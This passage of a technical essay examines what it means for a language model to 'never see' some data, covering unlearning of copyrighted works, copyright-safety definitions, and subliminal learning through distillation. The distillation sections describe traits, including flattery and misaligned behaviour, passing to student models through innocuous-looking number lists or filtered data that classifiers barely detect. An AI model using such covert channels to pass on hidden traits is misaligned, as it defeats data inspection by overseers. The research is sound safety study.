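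For the main experiment, Jha and colleagues took six open models with 7 to 32 billion weights and chose 50 works that each model could partly recite (38 for one model). They counted a stretch of text as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least one in a thousand to the exact next 100. They then built several forget sets. Two used a keyword search of the training data and one used a search for exact matches, with at most 128 passages per work. The last was the complete text of each work, cut into overlapping passages. Because it included the passages used to test the models, they treat it as a check on the benchmark and not as a practical method.

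The table gives averages over the six models when SimNPO is used, an unlearning algorithm that makes the forget set less probable. "Other works" are all the songs and books that nobody asked to remove. The last column shows the change in the models' accuracy on questions about the contents of the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

| Source of the forget set | Fall in recitable text, requested works | Fall in recitable text, other works | Answers about the works |
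|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 points |
| Keyword search, later training data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 points |
| Exact matches, later training data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 points |
| Complete text of the works | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 points |

The searches range widely across the corpus but return few passages, and with this algorithm they removed only a fifth of the text the models could recite. Using the complete works removed nearly all of it, along with most of the models' ability to recite anything else. Some models also got worse at general tasks, with Llama 3.1 losing 38 points on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

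A small fall in recitable text does not mean that the search found the wrong passages. When Jha and colleagues gave the same forget sets from the first keyword search to another algorithm, UNDIAL, the average fall for three of the models rose from 10.5% to 98.2%, though the fall for other works also rose, from 18.7% to 83.5%. With the complete works as the forget set, UNDIAL was equally thorough and left general abilities almost untouched, but recitable text from other works still fell by 84%. The forget sets also differ greatly in size. For the largest model, the searches produced between 2,700 and 6,400 passages, while the complete works produced 67,323, which meant far more training steps.

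Jha and colleagues attribute the damage to the overlap in language between many works. Another possible explanation is that the algorithms mainly taught the models to stop reciting any lyrics or literature. The retain set consisted only of Wikipedia text, so nothing in the training encouraged a model to keep reciting the other songs. An experiment with other songs in the retain set could distinguish between these explanations.

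Neither column is close to what a model that never saw the 50 works would produce. A model retrained without them would still have all the other songs in its data and would recite those about as well as before. It would probably also recite some of the deleted text, as the retrained models in the deletion experiment did. A fall of 100% is therefore too large by that standard, although it is exactly right for a rights holder who wants the output to stop.

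### Models trained without access to a work

Copyright law has its own use for a model that never saw X. In the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Similarity by pure chance is allowed. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

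p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

With k = 3, for example, the model is at most eight times as likely to produce a copy of C as a model that had no access to C.

The most direct choice for safe_C is a model retrained after deleting every record that gives access to C. That would take one training run per work, so Vyas and colleagues propose a shortcut. They split the data into two parts, train a model on each, and combine the two models q₁ and q₂ into

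p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose one part contains a poem and the other part contains a different poem. Each model recites its own poem half the time and otherwise they behave identically. The smaller of the two probabilities is practically zero for both poems, so the combined model recites neither.

Now suppose that both parts contain a reprint of the same poem, and both models recite it half the time. The smaller probability is then one half, and the combined model recites the poem as often as they do. It also gets k = 0, the best possible score, because it is identical to both models that are supposed to be safe. Vyas and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that each work occurs in only one record. They suggest deduplicating first, or grouping records by content or author so that related ones stay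 together. If a work occurs in up to m records, splitting the data into m + 1 parts guarantees that at least one part doesn't contain it. For a song that occurs in 147 documents, this requires training 148 models, each on less than 1% of the data.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, builds derivatives into the definition. The name comes from reverse engineering, where a company gives its engineers a description of a competitor's product but never the product itself, so that whatever they build is their own. Cohen imagines a graph with an arrow from each work to every work that stems from it in the sense that matters for copyright. The training data without access to a work c is then

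scrub(D, c) = the records in D that do not stem from c

and the reference model is the one trained on scrub(D, c). This is the definition by origin that Liu and colleagues' scrambled news articles seemed to call for. It removes the Python file with Astley's lyrics even if a programmer has changed every line break. It keeps the 1910 poem when the work in question is "Red Terror", because nothing can stem from a later work. It also keeps an article that tells the story of a novel in fresh words, since copyright protects expression and leaves ideas free.

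Cohen uses this reference to say when a user of the real model is safe. Take a user who would copy a protected work with probability at most β when working with the clean-room model. A training method is clean if this user copies with probability at most κ when working with the real one. Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this when the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one record stems from any protected work. The reason is simple. In a golden dataset, D and scrub(D, c) differ by at most one record, and differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result. Adding up the risk over the N protected works behind the data gives

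κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

With N = 20,000, ε = 1, δ = 0 and a very careful user (β = 10⁻⁹), the risk of copying is at most about 1 in 18,000.

This guarantee depends mostly on the golden condition. If ten records stem from each protected work, the privacy guarantee has to cover a change of ten records, and e^ε becomes e^(10ε). The limit on the risk then rises from 1 in 18,000 to 44%. Cohen thinks people could assemble a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, at some expense, but calls the task hopeless for pretraining data. It would require knowing which records share a source, even when the source itself isn't in the data.

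Both definitions thus depend on somebody finding the derivatives first. Vyas and colleagues mention this as a condition for their method, while Cohen builds it into the graph and leaves the law to decide where the arrows go. Cohen's version seems closer to what an author means by "never saw my book". Cohen also discusses a criticism by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that supports this view. They note that a defendant can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. A reference model trained on the reprints would allow that excuse. Cohen also shows that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user reconstruct a work by collecting a few bits of it from each of many prompts.

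### Facts that no document states

Facts are even harder to delete, because a model can learn a fact from records that neither contain it nor stem from it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by replacing the names of five cities, including Paris, with meaningless ones such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of each hidden city's distance and direction from known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and added some noise to the distances. Each hidden city had 5,045 such statements, none of which gave its real name.

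The fine-tuned models gave the city's correct name 56% of the time on average when asked for it directly. When asked about local food, they assigned an average probability of 57% to the right answer, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They wrote out no reasoning in either case. An ordinary GPT-3.5 failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training.

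Models can learn a pattern even when each record contains very little information. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on single tosses of biased coins and tested whether the models could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. From the probabilities the models gave the two answers, the researchers could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Deleting any one toss from the training data would have made practically no difference.

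Averaging over random exclusions, as in the experiment with 400 models, would give each of these records a score near zero, even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. There is also no obvious set to delete. Distances to three known cities are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, so a person with a map could find Paris from a few leftover statements, though a model would need many more. The number of records that must be deleted therefore depends on how well the learner draws conclusions, and a stronger model may infer a fact from a corpus where a weaker one could not.

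These conditions were favourable because the fine-tuning data covered a single narrow task. The models did poorly on more complicated tasks, such as recognizing a random mixture of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and today's models are much stronger than either. Later studies have found related abilities. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour can describe it when asked, and models can use facts from earlier training data to interpret examples they meet later.

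Even when simple logic connects the facts, there can be more than one choice of which records to delete. Jha and colleagues mention research on whether a model can still deduce a deleted fact from the facts it keeps. Suppose the training data says that Ann is Ben's mother, that Carl is Ben's full brother, and that Ann is Carl's mother. Deleting only the third statement achieves little, because it follows from the other two. Deleting either of those as well makes it underivable. As with Bizet and Verdi, two equally small deletions produce two different reference models, one trained without the statement about Ben's mother and the other without the statement about his brother.

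Repetition matters for facts as it does for passages. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with one group's biographies appearing ten times as often as the others. They then tried to make the models unlearn facts such as a person's employer, using a forget set of questions and answers even though the models had learned the facts from biographies. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions dropped below 20% for frequent and rare people alike. But when given the beginning of a biography, the model still completed the employer about 20 points more accurately for the frequent group. Teaching it to answer "I don't know" left its accuracy on the biographies at 98% or above. Since the people were invented, a model retrained without their biographies could only have guessed.

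Developers can remove an entire topic instead of choosing individual records. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of pretraining data, first with a list of suspicious terms and then with a classifier. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the topic, far better than models protected only after pretraining. But the models could still use the missing information when it was included in the prompt.

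This is probably the clearest example of a model that never saw something, partly because the topic is so broad. The filter could discard harmless biology along with the dangerous kind, removing many of the hints from which a model might have inferred the dangerous material. But because the topic is so broad, the model can't serve as a reference for any single fact. If it fails a question about one pathogen, nobody can tell whether it lacks that fact or the background needed to understand the question.

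### How far the consequences reach

All these deletions only remove material from the actual training data, so they can't add what people would have written if the song had never existed. Whoever wrote the Stack Overflow answer happened to choose Astley's lyrics as filler text, and would otherwise have used different words. Deleting the whole answer removes programming advice that didn't depend on the song, while deleting only the lyrics leaves a gap where the other filler would have been. Similarly, the reporter who covered the flash mob would have written about something else that day.

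Let D′ be the data that a crawler would have collected if nobody had ever written X. D′ contains texts that are not in D, so no deletion can turn D into D′. The gap between D without X and D′ grows over time as X influences other texts. For example, people parody a famous song, others comment on the parody, and somebody who has never heard the song picks up a phrase from the comments. Developers now add to this because, as Spiesberger and colleagues note, they often deliberately generate reworded training text in bulk.

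Every practical definition has to limit which of a work's consequences are deleted along with it. An n-gram filter removes only text that repeats the work's wording. Cohen's definition covers the work and what copyright law counts as its derivatives, so a report on the flash mob that quotes no lyrics stays in. Vyas and colleagues mention a third option, training the safe model only on data older than the work. This removes every consequence without a search, but it also removes all other data produced since. The loss is small for an article from last week, but for a song from 1987 it is practically the whole web, and a comparison with such a model would mostly measure the effect of the missing decades.

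For most purposes, we don't need to know what people would have written if X had never existed. A songwriter who objects to a model reciting their lyrics wants the copies and quotations removed, and doesn't care what a reporter would have written instead of quoting them. A historian who asks how a novel changed the way people write would need to know what they would have written without it, but can't find out by retraining a model.

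In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan define a strict version of the demand. They compare a case where a person gives data to an organisation and later asks it to delete everything with one where the person never contacts the organisation. The organisation complies only if its stored state and everything the rest of the world has seen have nearly the same probability distribution in both cases. An organisation that published the data before the request therefore fails, however carefully it cleans its own files. The *General Data Protection Regulation* is more lenient on this point, with its duty to take reasonable steps.

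A language model's weights are part of its developer's stored state, so the developer would have to retrain the model or do something equivalent. The condition on the rest of the world is harder to meet. If the old model output the record to even one user, that user has seen something they would not have seen otherwise, and retraining cannot change that. The user may also have posted the text online, where the next crawl will collect it.

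## A model trained on the output of a model that saw the data

A model that trains on text written by an earlier model can pick up something of the data the earlier model trained on, even when no search of the text would find that data.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained only on the numbers, came to prefer owls too. Researchers call this kind of training distillation, and they call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

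OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service behind the main experiments, but van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the design with open models:

1. Give a base model a standing instruction such as "You love owls." This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times.
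3. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on these answers, without the instruction.
5. Ask this student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

A control student is trained the same way, but on numbers the base model generated without the instruction. It serves as the reference model that never saw the trait.

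In an experiment with Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, the teacher was told to love Donald Trump. The student then named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from the control lists, with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The effect is uneven. Three of the ten Qwen students trained on numbers from a model that favoured a particular animal named that animal less often than the control did, and Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait. Training on chess moves instead of numbers also produced the effect, but more weakly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested.

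### Why the starting weights matter

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original experiments. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. It covers an idealized case in which teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step. The argument is short in a simplified form of the derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

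Let Δ_T be the teacher's change of weights, a step that lowers its loss on owls. Let J be the matrix of slopes that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the number outputs. The teacher's number outputs have then changed by about J Δ_T. A student that takes one gradient step of size η towards those outputs, with squared error as its loss, changes its weights by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

and therefore

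Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Since the teacher's step was in the direction that lowers the owl loss fastest, to a first approximation the student's step can't raise that loss, whatever the student trains on.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its preference for owls is a, its number output is a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same wiring and starting weights is then trained to match that output. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student is wired differently, so that its number output is b − a, the same training gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. This student matches the teacher's number output just as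 well, but its preference for owls falls to −0.5. In a real network, the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others, so models with different starting weights differ in much the same way as these two students.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training by repeating another of the original experiments, which uses a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student had the same starting weights and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 seeds, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.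 When Kitkana and Arora removed the small part of each training step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

In language models, the teacher's instruction seems to act like a constant push on the model's internal state. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the direction of this push and found that training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar one. Cancelling the push in the teacher removed nearly all of the effect. The directions are specific to each model. Pushing OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that having the same random noise in the teacher's and student's weights strengthens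 the effect. This suggests that the link between owls and numbers arises largely by chance in a particular set of weights.

### How far the effect reaches

However, shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number lists, pairing models that differed in known ways. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and their median gain over matched controls. All the models are versions of Pythia with 160 million weights.

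| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect in every row is well above chance, but without shared weights it is typically tiny. There are exceptions, including one student in the last row that gained 61 points. Tang and colleagues had to train some of these models themselves because the published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones.

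The effect also depends on how the student trains. Most of these experiments leave the base model's weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, usually of a type called LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports no effect when all the weights were trained. It also reports that the preference often vanished when the standing instruction in the test differed from the one in training. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the matching instruction and in 13% with none.

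*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the first conclusion. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. A developer who finds no effect when testing a dataset in a small run therefore can't rule one out in a larger run.

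Skills can pass from teacher to student as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed everything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In another experiment, they trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on lists of numbers generated by this teacher replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. By any definition based on copies or paraphrases, these students never saw X, but the first would still be a poor reference model for measuring how well a model counts letters without special training.

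### Distillation that leaves an ability behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly indistinguishable. But when they fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A student that started from random weights and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

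A retrained model is rarely available to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tried distilling models that had been through ordinary unlearning. In one test, they started with a model that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. An unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible cut its accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. A little fine-tuning restored the lost ability. When they first distilled the unlearned model into a student with random starting weights, fine-tuning restored the ability far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as in a model that had never trained on multiplication or division. They tried ten learning rates for the fine-tuning and report the one that restored the ability best.

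Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tested a compromise that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. If θ stands for the unlearned weights and N for random noise, the student starts from

(1 − α) θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. At its strongest, this method was as durable as retraining and used 60–80% of the compute. It worked less cleanly on Gemma 2, a ready-made model with 2 billion weights, where it slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered a general exam score by 4.88%. The repair there used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

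The two results are compatible because both the students and the teachers differ. The owl student starts as a copy of the model its teacher was made from, so the same accidental links between weights and outputs work in both. Lee and colleagues' student shares its teacher's architecture but not its starting weights. The owl teacher's trait slightly shifts the numbers it writes. The unlearned teacher still has its old ability in its weights, but the ability hardly affects its predictions, and the student learns only from those. Some of the ability could still reach the student, as the bottom row of the table above suggests, and a test of relearning speed might miss a small amount.

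Lee and colleagues distilled on the original mixture of languages, so their student was trained on the same Korean documents as the model that had learned Korean. The student learned almost no Korean because its target at each position was the teacher's prediction rather than the actual next token. A search of its training data would find all of those Korean documents, while a search of the owl-loving student's data would find no mention of owls.

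### Parts that developers built with X

Generated text is only one way for X to shape a model that never trained on it. Liu and colleagues' objection that membership definitions ignore other information reaching the training algorithm applies to several parts of the process. Let E be the earlier data from which developers built these parts, and c(E) the parts themselves. The standard definition, A(D ∖ X, s), then splits into two:

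inherited: A(D ∖ X, c(E), s)

rebuilt: A(D ∖ X, c(E ∖ X), s)

The inherited version gives the effect of training directly on X, and the rebuilt version gives the effect of X through every route that c covers. A developer who wants to know what the next model would lose without a dataset will keep the existing parts, so the inherited version is the right comparison. A person who wants every consequence of their data removed is asking for the rebuilt version.

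Rebuilding synthetic data without X means retraining the model that wrote the text and having it write everything again. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) shows that this is still necessary when the text is a faithful paraphrase of other text. Student models trained on a biased model's paraphrases picked up its preference for an animal. The effect was strong for two of five animals, although the researchers could not fully rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases and the originals. If another company's model wrote the text, the developer can't retrain that model without X, so it can only keep the text or discard all of it.

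A filter can pass on a preference without anyone writing a new word. Feng and colleagues tested a method that selects from existing pairs of answers, each consisting of a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻ to a prompt p. A model π scores each pair with and without an instruction i to love owls:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, i) − log π(r⁻ | p, i)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

If the instruction raises the log-probability of the preferred answer from −20 to −18 and lowers that of the rejected one from −20 to −21, the pair scores 3. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs came to favour owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to pass flattery or misaligned behaviour to several different student models, so using a different base model does not prevent the effect. Deleting X from the data does not change which examples were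 selected, so a rebuilt reference needs a new selection by a filter that never saw X. This would not work for the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, because a filter trained without data on dangerous biology could not remove it, so their models have to inherit the filter's selection.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model trains on the judge's scores but not on its words. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the model still picked up a judge's trait in 17 of 48 experimental set-ups, and that removing the difference in scores between judges stopped the transfer. If X was in the judge's training data, a reference model rebuilt without X therefore needs a new judge, also trained without X, and new scores for every answer.

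Tokenizers contain a trace of X that people can sometimes read. Developers build the list of tokens from frequent strings in a sample of text, so a name that occurs often enough can get its own token. Rebuilding the tokenizer without X could change how it splits every other document, and per-token losses would no longer be comparable. Lee and colleagues kept the tokenizer fixed. Their "English-only" model uses the one Google made for Gemma 2, almost certainly from text that included Korean.

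Settings such as the learning rate carry over from earlier runs, and they can matter a lot. Feng and colleagues found that the smallest adapters hardly picked up the love of cats at the single learning rate Nief and colleagues had used for all adapters, but picked it up better than larger ones at the learning rates that brought out the preference most. A developer who chooses settings by their score on a leaked test lets the test shape the model through those settings, even after deleting every question from the training data. A rebuilt reference would need a new search for settings, judged on a different test. Lee and colleagues took their settings from earlier work and used the same learning rate for the model that read Korean and the one that didn't.

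## Deleting one example and retraining with many random seeds

Rebuilding filters, judges and settings without X takes a lot of work, so in most experiments researchers leave these parts unchanged and delete as little as possible. The smallest deletion is one record, which data attribution researchers call an example. In leave-one-out retraining, a researcher trains one model on all the data and another on all but one example, then compares the two models on a test item, called the query.

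The method comes from statistics, where it often works well. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates it with four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. The line that best fits all four predicts a height of 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. Without the 3 kg chair, the prediction is 100 cm, so including that chair lowers it by 5 cm. Repeating the calculation always gives the same result, because each set of points has only one line of best fit.

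A neural network has many sets of weights that fit its data about equally well, and the seed decides which of them training reaches. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the simple definition of leave-one-out assumes training with no randomness. The usual solution is to average over seeds. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the query, the expected leave-one-out effect of an example x is

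E[f(A(D ∖ {x}, s))] − E[f(A(D, s))]

where E is the average over seeds s. Feldman's memorization score is the same comparison with the terms swapped and the deleted example itself as the query. Copies of x stay in the data on both sides, so the definition takes the narrowest view of what to remove, and the remaining difficulty is the randomness of training.

### How many runs one example takes

Suppose that deleting an example raises the loss on a query by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies across models trained on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we train one model with the example and one without it, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, which is seven times the effect. If the losses follow a bell curve, a single pair of models will show the effect in the wrong direction 44% of the time.

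With n independent runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

√(2σ²/n)

where σ is 0.05. Making the effect twice its standard error takes 200 runs per side, so 400 runs to measure one number. Even then, the measured effect would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance about half the time. Passing it four times out of five takes about 390 runs per side.

Pairing the runs helps. If both runs of a pair start from the same weights and go through the data in the same order, an unlucky start affects both, and much of the luck cancels out. When the results of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

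√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n)

and the required number of pairs is 200 × (1 − ρ). That is 20 pairs for a correlation of 0.9 and 100 pairs for 0.5. Pairing leaves the average effect the same, so both designs estimate the same thing. Cosma and Finke's finding that models with the same seed had much more similar internal representations suggests that the correlation can be high. But small differences can grow during training, and a long run may lose much of the benefit.

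The required number of runs grows with the square of the precision, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out. Measuring an effect of 0.005 would take 800 independent runs per side instead of 200. Every example can share the same runs on the full data, so measuring 1,000 examples with 20 paired seeds takes 20 × 1,001 = 20,020 runs.

### Scores that change with the starting weights

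K and Søgaard measured how much leave-one-out scores vary between training runs. They trained small classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using about 1,000 training images, and handwritten As from Bs, using about 800. They deleted each image in turn, retrained from the same starting weights and recorded the change in loss on 200 test images. Then they repeated the process from different starting weights.

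The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.043 for the digits and 0.008 for the letters. When the starting weights stayed the same and only the order of the data changed, the correlations were 0.112 and 0.004. The highest-scoring tenths of the images in the two sets overlapped by 19% for the digits and 12% for the letters, compared with 10% expected by chance. Each score came from a pair of runs with the same starting weights, but this pairing alone didn't make the scores repeatable.

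Low correlations don't prove that the examples have no stable effect. If each score is a fixed effect plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.043 means that the fixed effects account for 4.3% of the variation in scores. Averaging over R pairs of runs would then raise the correlation between two separate sets of averages to

0.043R / (1 + 0.043(R − 1))

which reaches 0.9 at about 200 pairs. For the letters it would take about 1,100 pairs, if the 0.008 is more than chance. The effects are probably tiny here because the task is so easy. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, and one zero more or less among hundreds of zeros hardly matters.

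K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out was a poor standard for judging attribution methods, and proposed averaging influence scores over many states of the model. They also found that the methods whose scores changed least between runs were the worst at finding training examples that an attacker had planted.

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that attribution methods that predicted the effect of large deletions well did much worse when only one example was deleted. They took this as a sign that the true effect of a single deletion is hard to measure. They also discuss a shortcut that other researchers had tried, which is to continue training the finished model without the example. The result may reflect the extra training more than the missing example. The finished model has also already trained on the example,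 so more training doesn't produce a model that never saw it.

### 2,550 runs of GPT-2

With enough paired seeds, researchers can measure the effect of deleting a single example from the training data of a small language model. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. They picked 50 of the passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. The queries were 487 other passages.

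Training went through the data three times, each time in 128 batches of eight passages. To pair the runs, Li and colleagues removed a passage from its batch, which then had seven passages, and left every other batch unchanged. As a result, only three of the 384 training steps differed in what the model read. Deleting the passage from the full list would have changed every later batch in each pass.

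Even this changes more than the removed passage. Training usually averages the loss over a batch, so in a batch of seven each remaining passage counts for one seventh of the average instead of one eighth. Giving the empty slot zero weight and still dividing by eight would avoid this. The difference is probably negligible after averaging over 50 shuffled orders, but "the same algorithm without x" doesn't specify which method to use.

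Li and colleagues used the measured effects to test two attribution methods that need no retraining. Both methods use gradients, the directions in which the weights should move to reduce the loss on a given text, to estimate how deleting a passage would change the loss on a query. For each query, the researchers compared the predicted ranking of the 50 deletions with the measured one. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for their method and 0.365 for an older one, LoGRA.

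Random predictions would give a correlation near zero, so the measured effects contain a real signal. The signal's strength is harder to judge because remaining seed noise lowers both correlations, so even a perfect method would score below 1. The reported confidence intervals, about ±0.012, account only for the choice of queries, not for how the results would change with another 50 seeds or another 50 deleted passages.

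Deleting a group of well-chosen examples has a much larger effect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted 128 passages from a corpus of 232,585, choosing those that their method ranked as most helpful for a query. Perplexity on the query, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.87 on average. Deleting the top 1% raised it by 2.87. These comparisons used only three paired seeds.

Anyone who deletes a large part of the corpus must also decide how long to train. Li and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so deleting 25% of the corpus also removed a quarter of the training steps. If they had kept the number of steps fixed instead, the model would have trained on each remaining passage a third more often. Either run could be described as "the same training without X", but neither isolates the effect of the missing text. The choice hardly matters when only one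 passage is deleted.

### Deleting half the data instead of one example

Most researchers who test attribution methods avoid single deletions and use the linear datamodeling score. It takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train several models with different seeds on each subset, and average their results on a query.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the attribution method's scores for the examples in it.
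4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results, and average it over many queries.

Suppose a method gives three examples the scores 3, 1 and −1. The three pairs then have predicted totals of 4, 2 and 0. If the results of models trained on these pairs are in the same order, the method's score on the test is 1. Random halves of a dataset differ in thousands of examples, so they produce bigger differences in results than single deletions do. The test still takes a lot of compute. For CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues needed 2,000 training runs to cover 100 subsets with 20 seeds each.

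Seed noise lowers this score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let σ_F² be the variance between subsets in the true average result, and σ_ε² the variance between seeds for the same subset. Their ratio is

λ = σ_ε² / σ_F²

Averaging R seeds leaves noise with variance σ_ε²/R in each measured result. The noise has nothing to do with the predictions, so their covariance with the measured results stays the same, but the variance of the measured results grows from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the noise multiplies it by

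1 / √(1 + λ/R)

This holds for the ordinary correlation, and Vary and colleagues found that the rank correlation behaved almost the same way in their tests. They estimated λ for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, BERT on QNLI (a test of whether a sentence answers a question) and GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles). The last three columns of the table show the formula's results for their estimates.

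| Task | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, an attribution method that predicted the true averages perfectly would score only 0.48 with one seed per subset. More subsets wouldn't help, because each new result would be just as noisy. It is therefore risky to compare scores from papers that used different numbers of seeds.

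The language tasks are much less noisy, probably because the models in such experiments don't start from random weights. In Bae and colleagues' version of the two tasks, each run fine-tuned an already trained BERT or GPT-2, so the runs shared most of their training. The low ratios may therefore not apply to pretraining.

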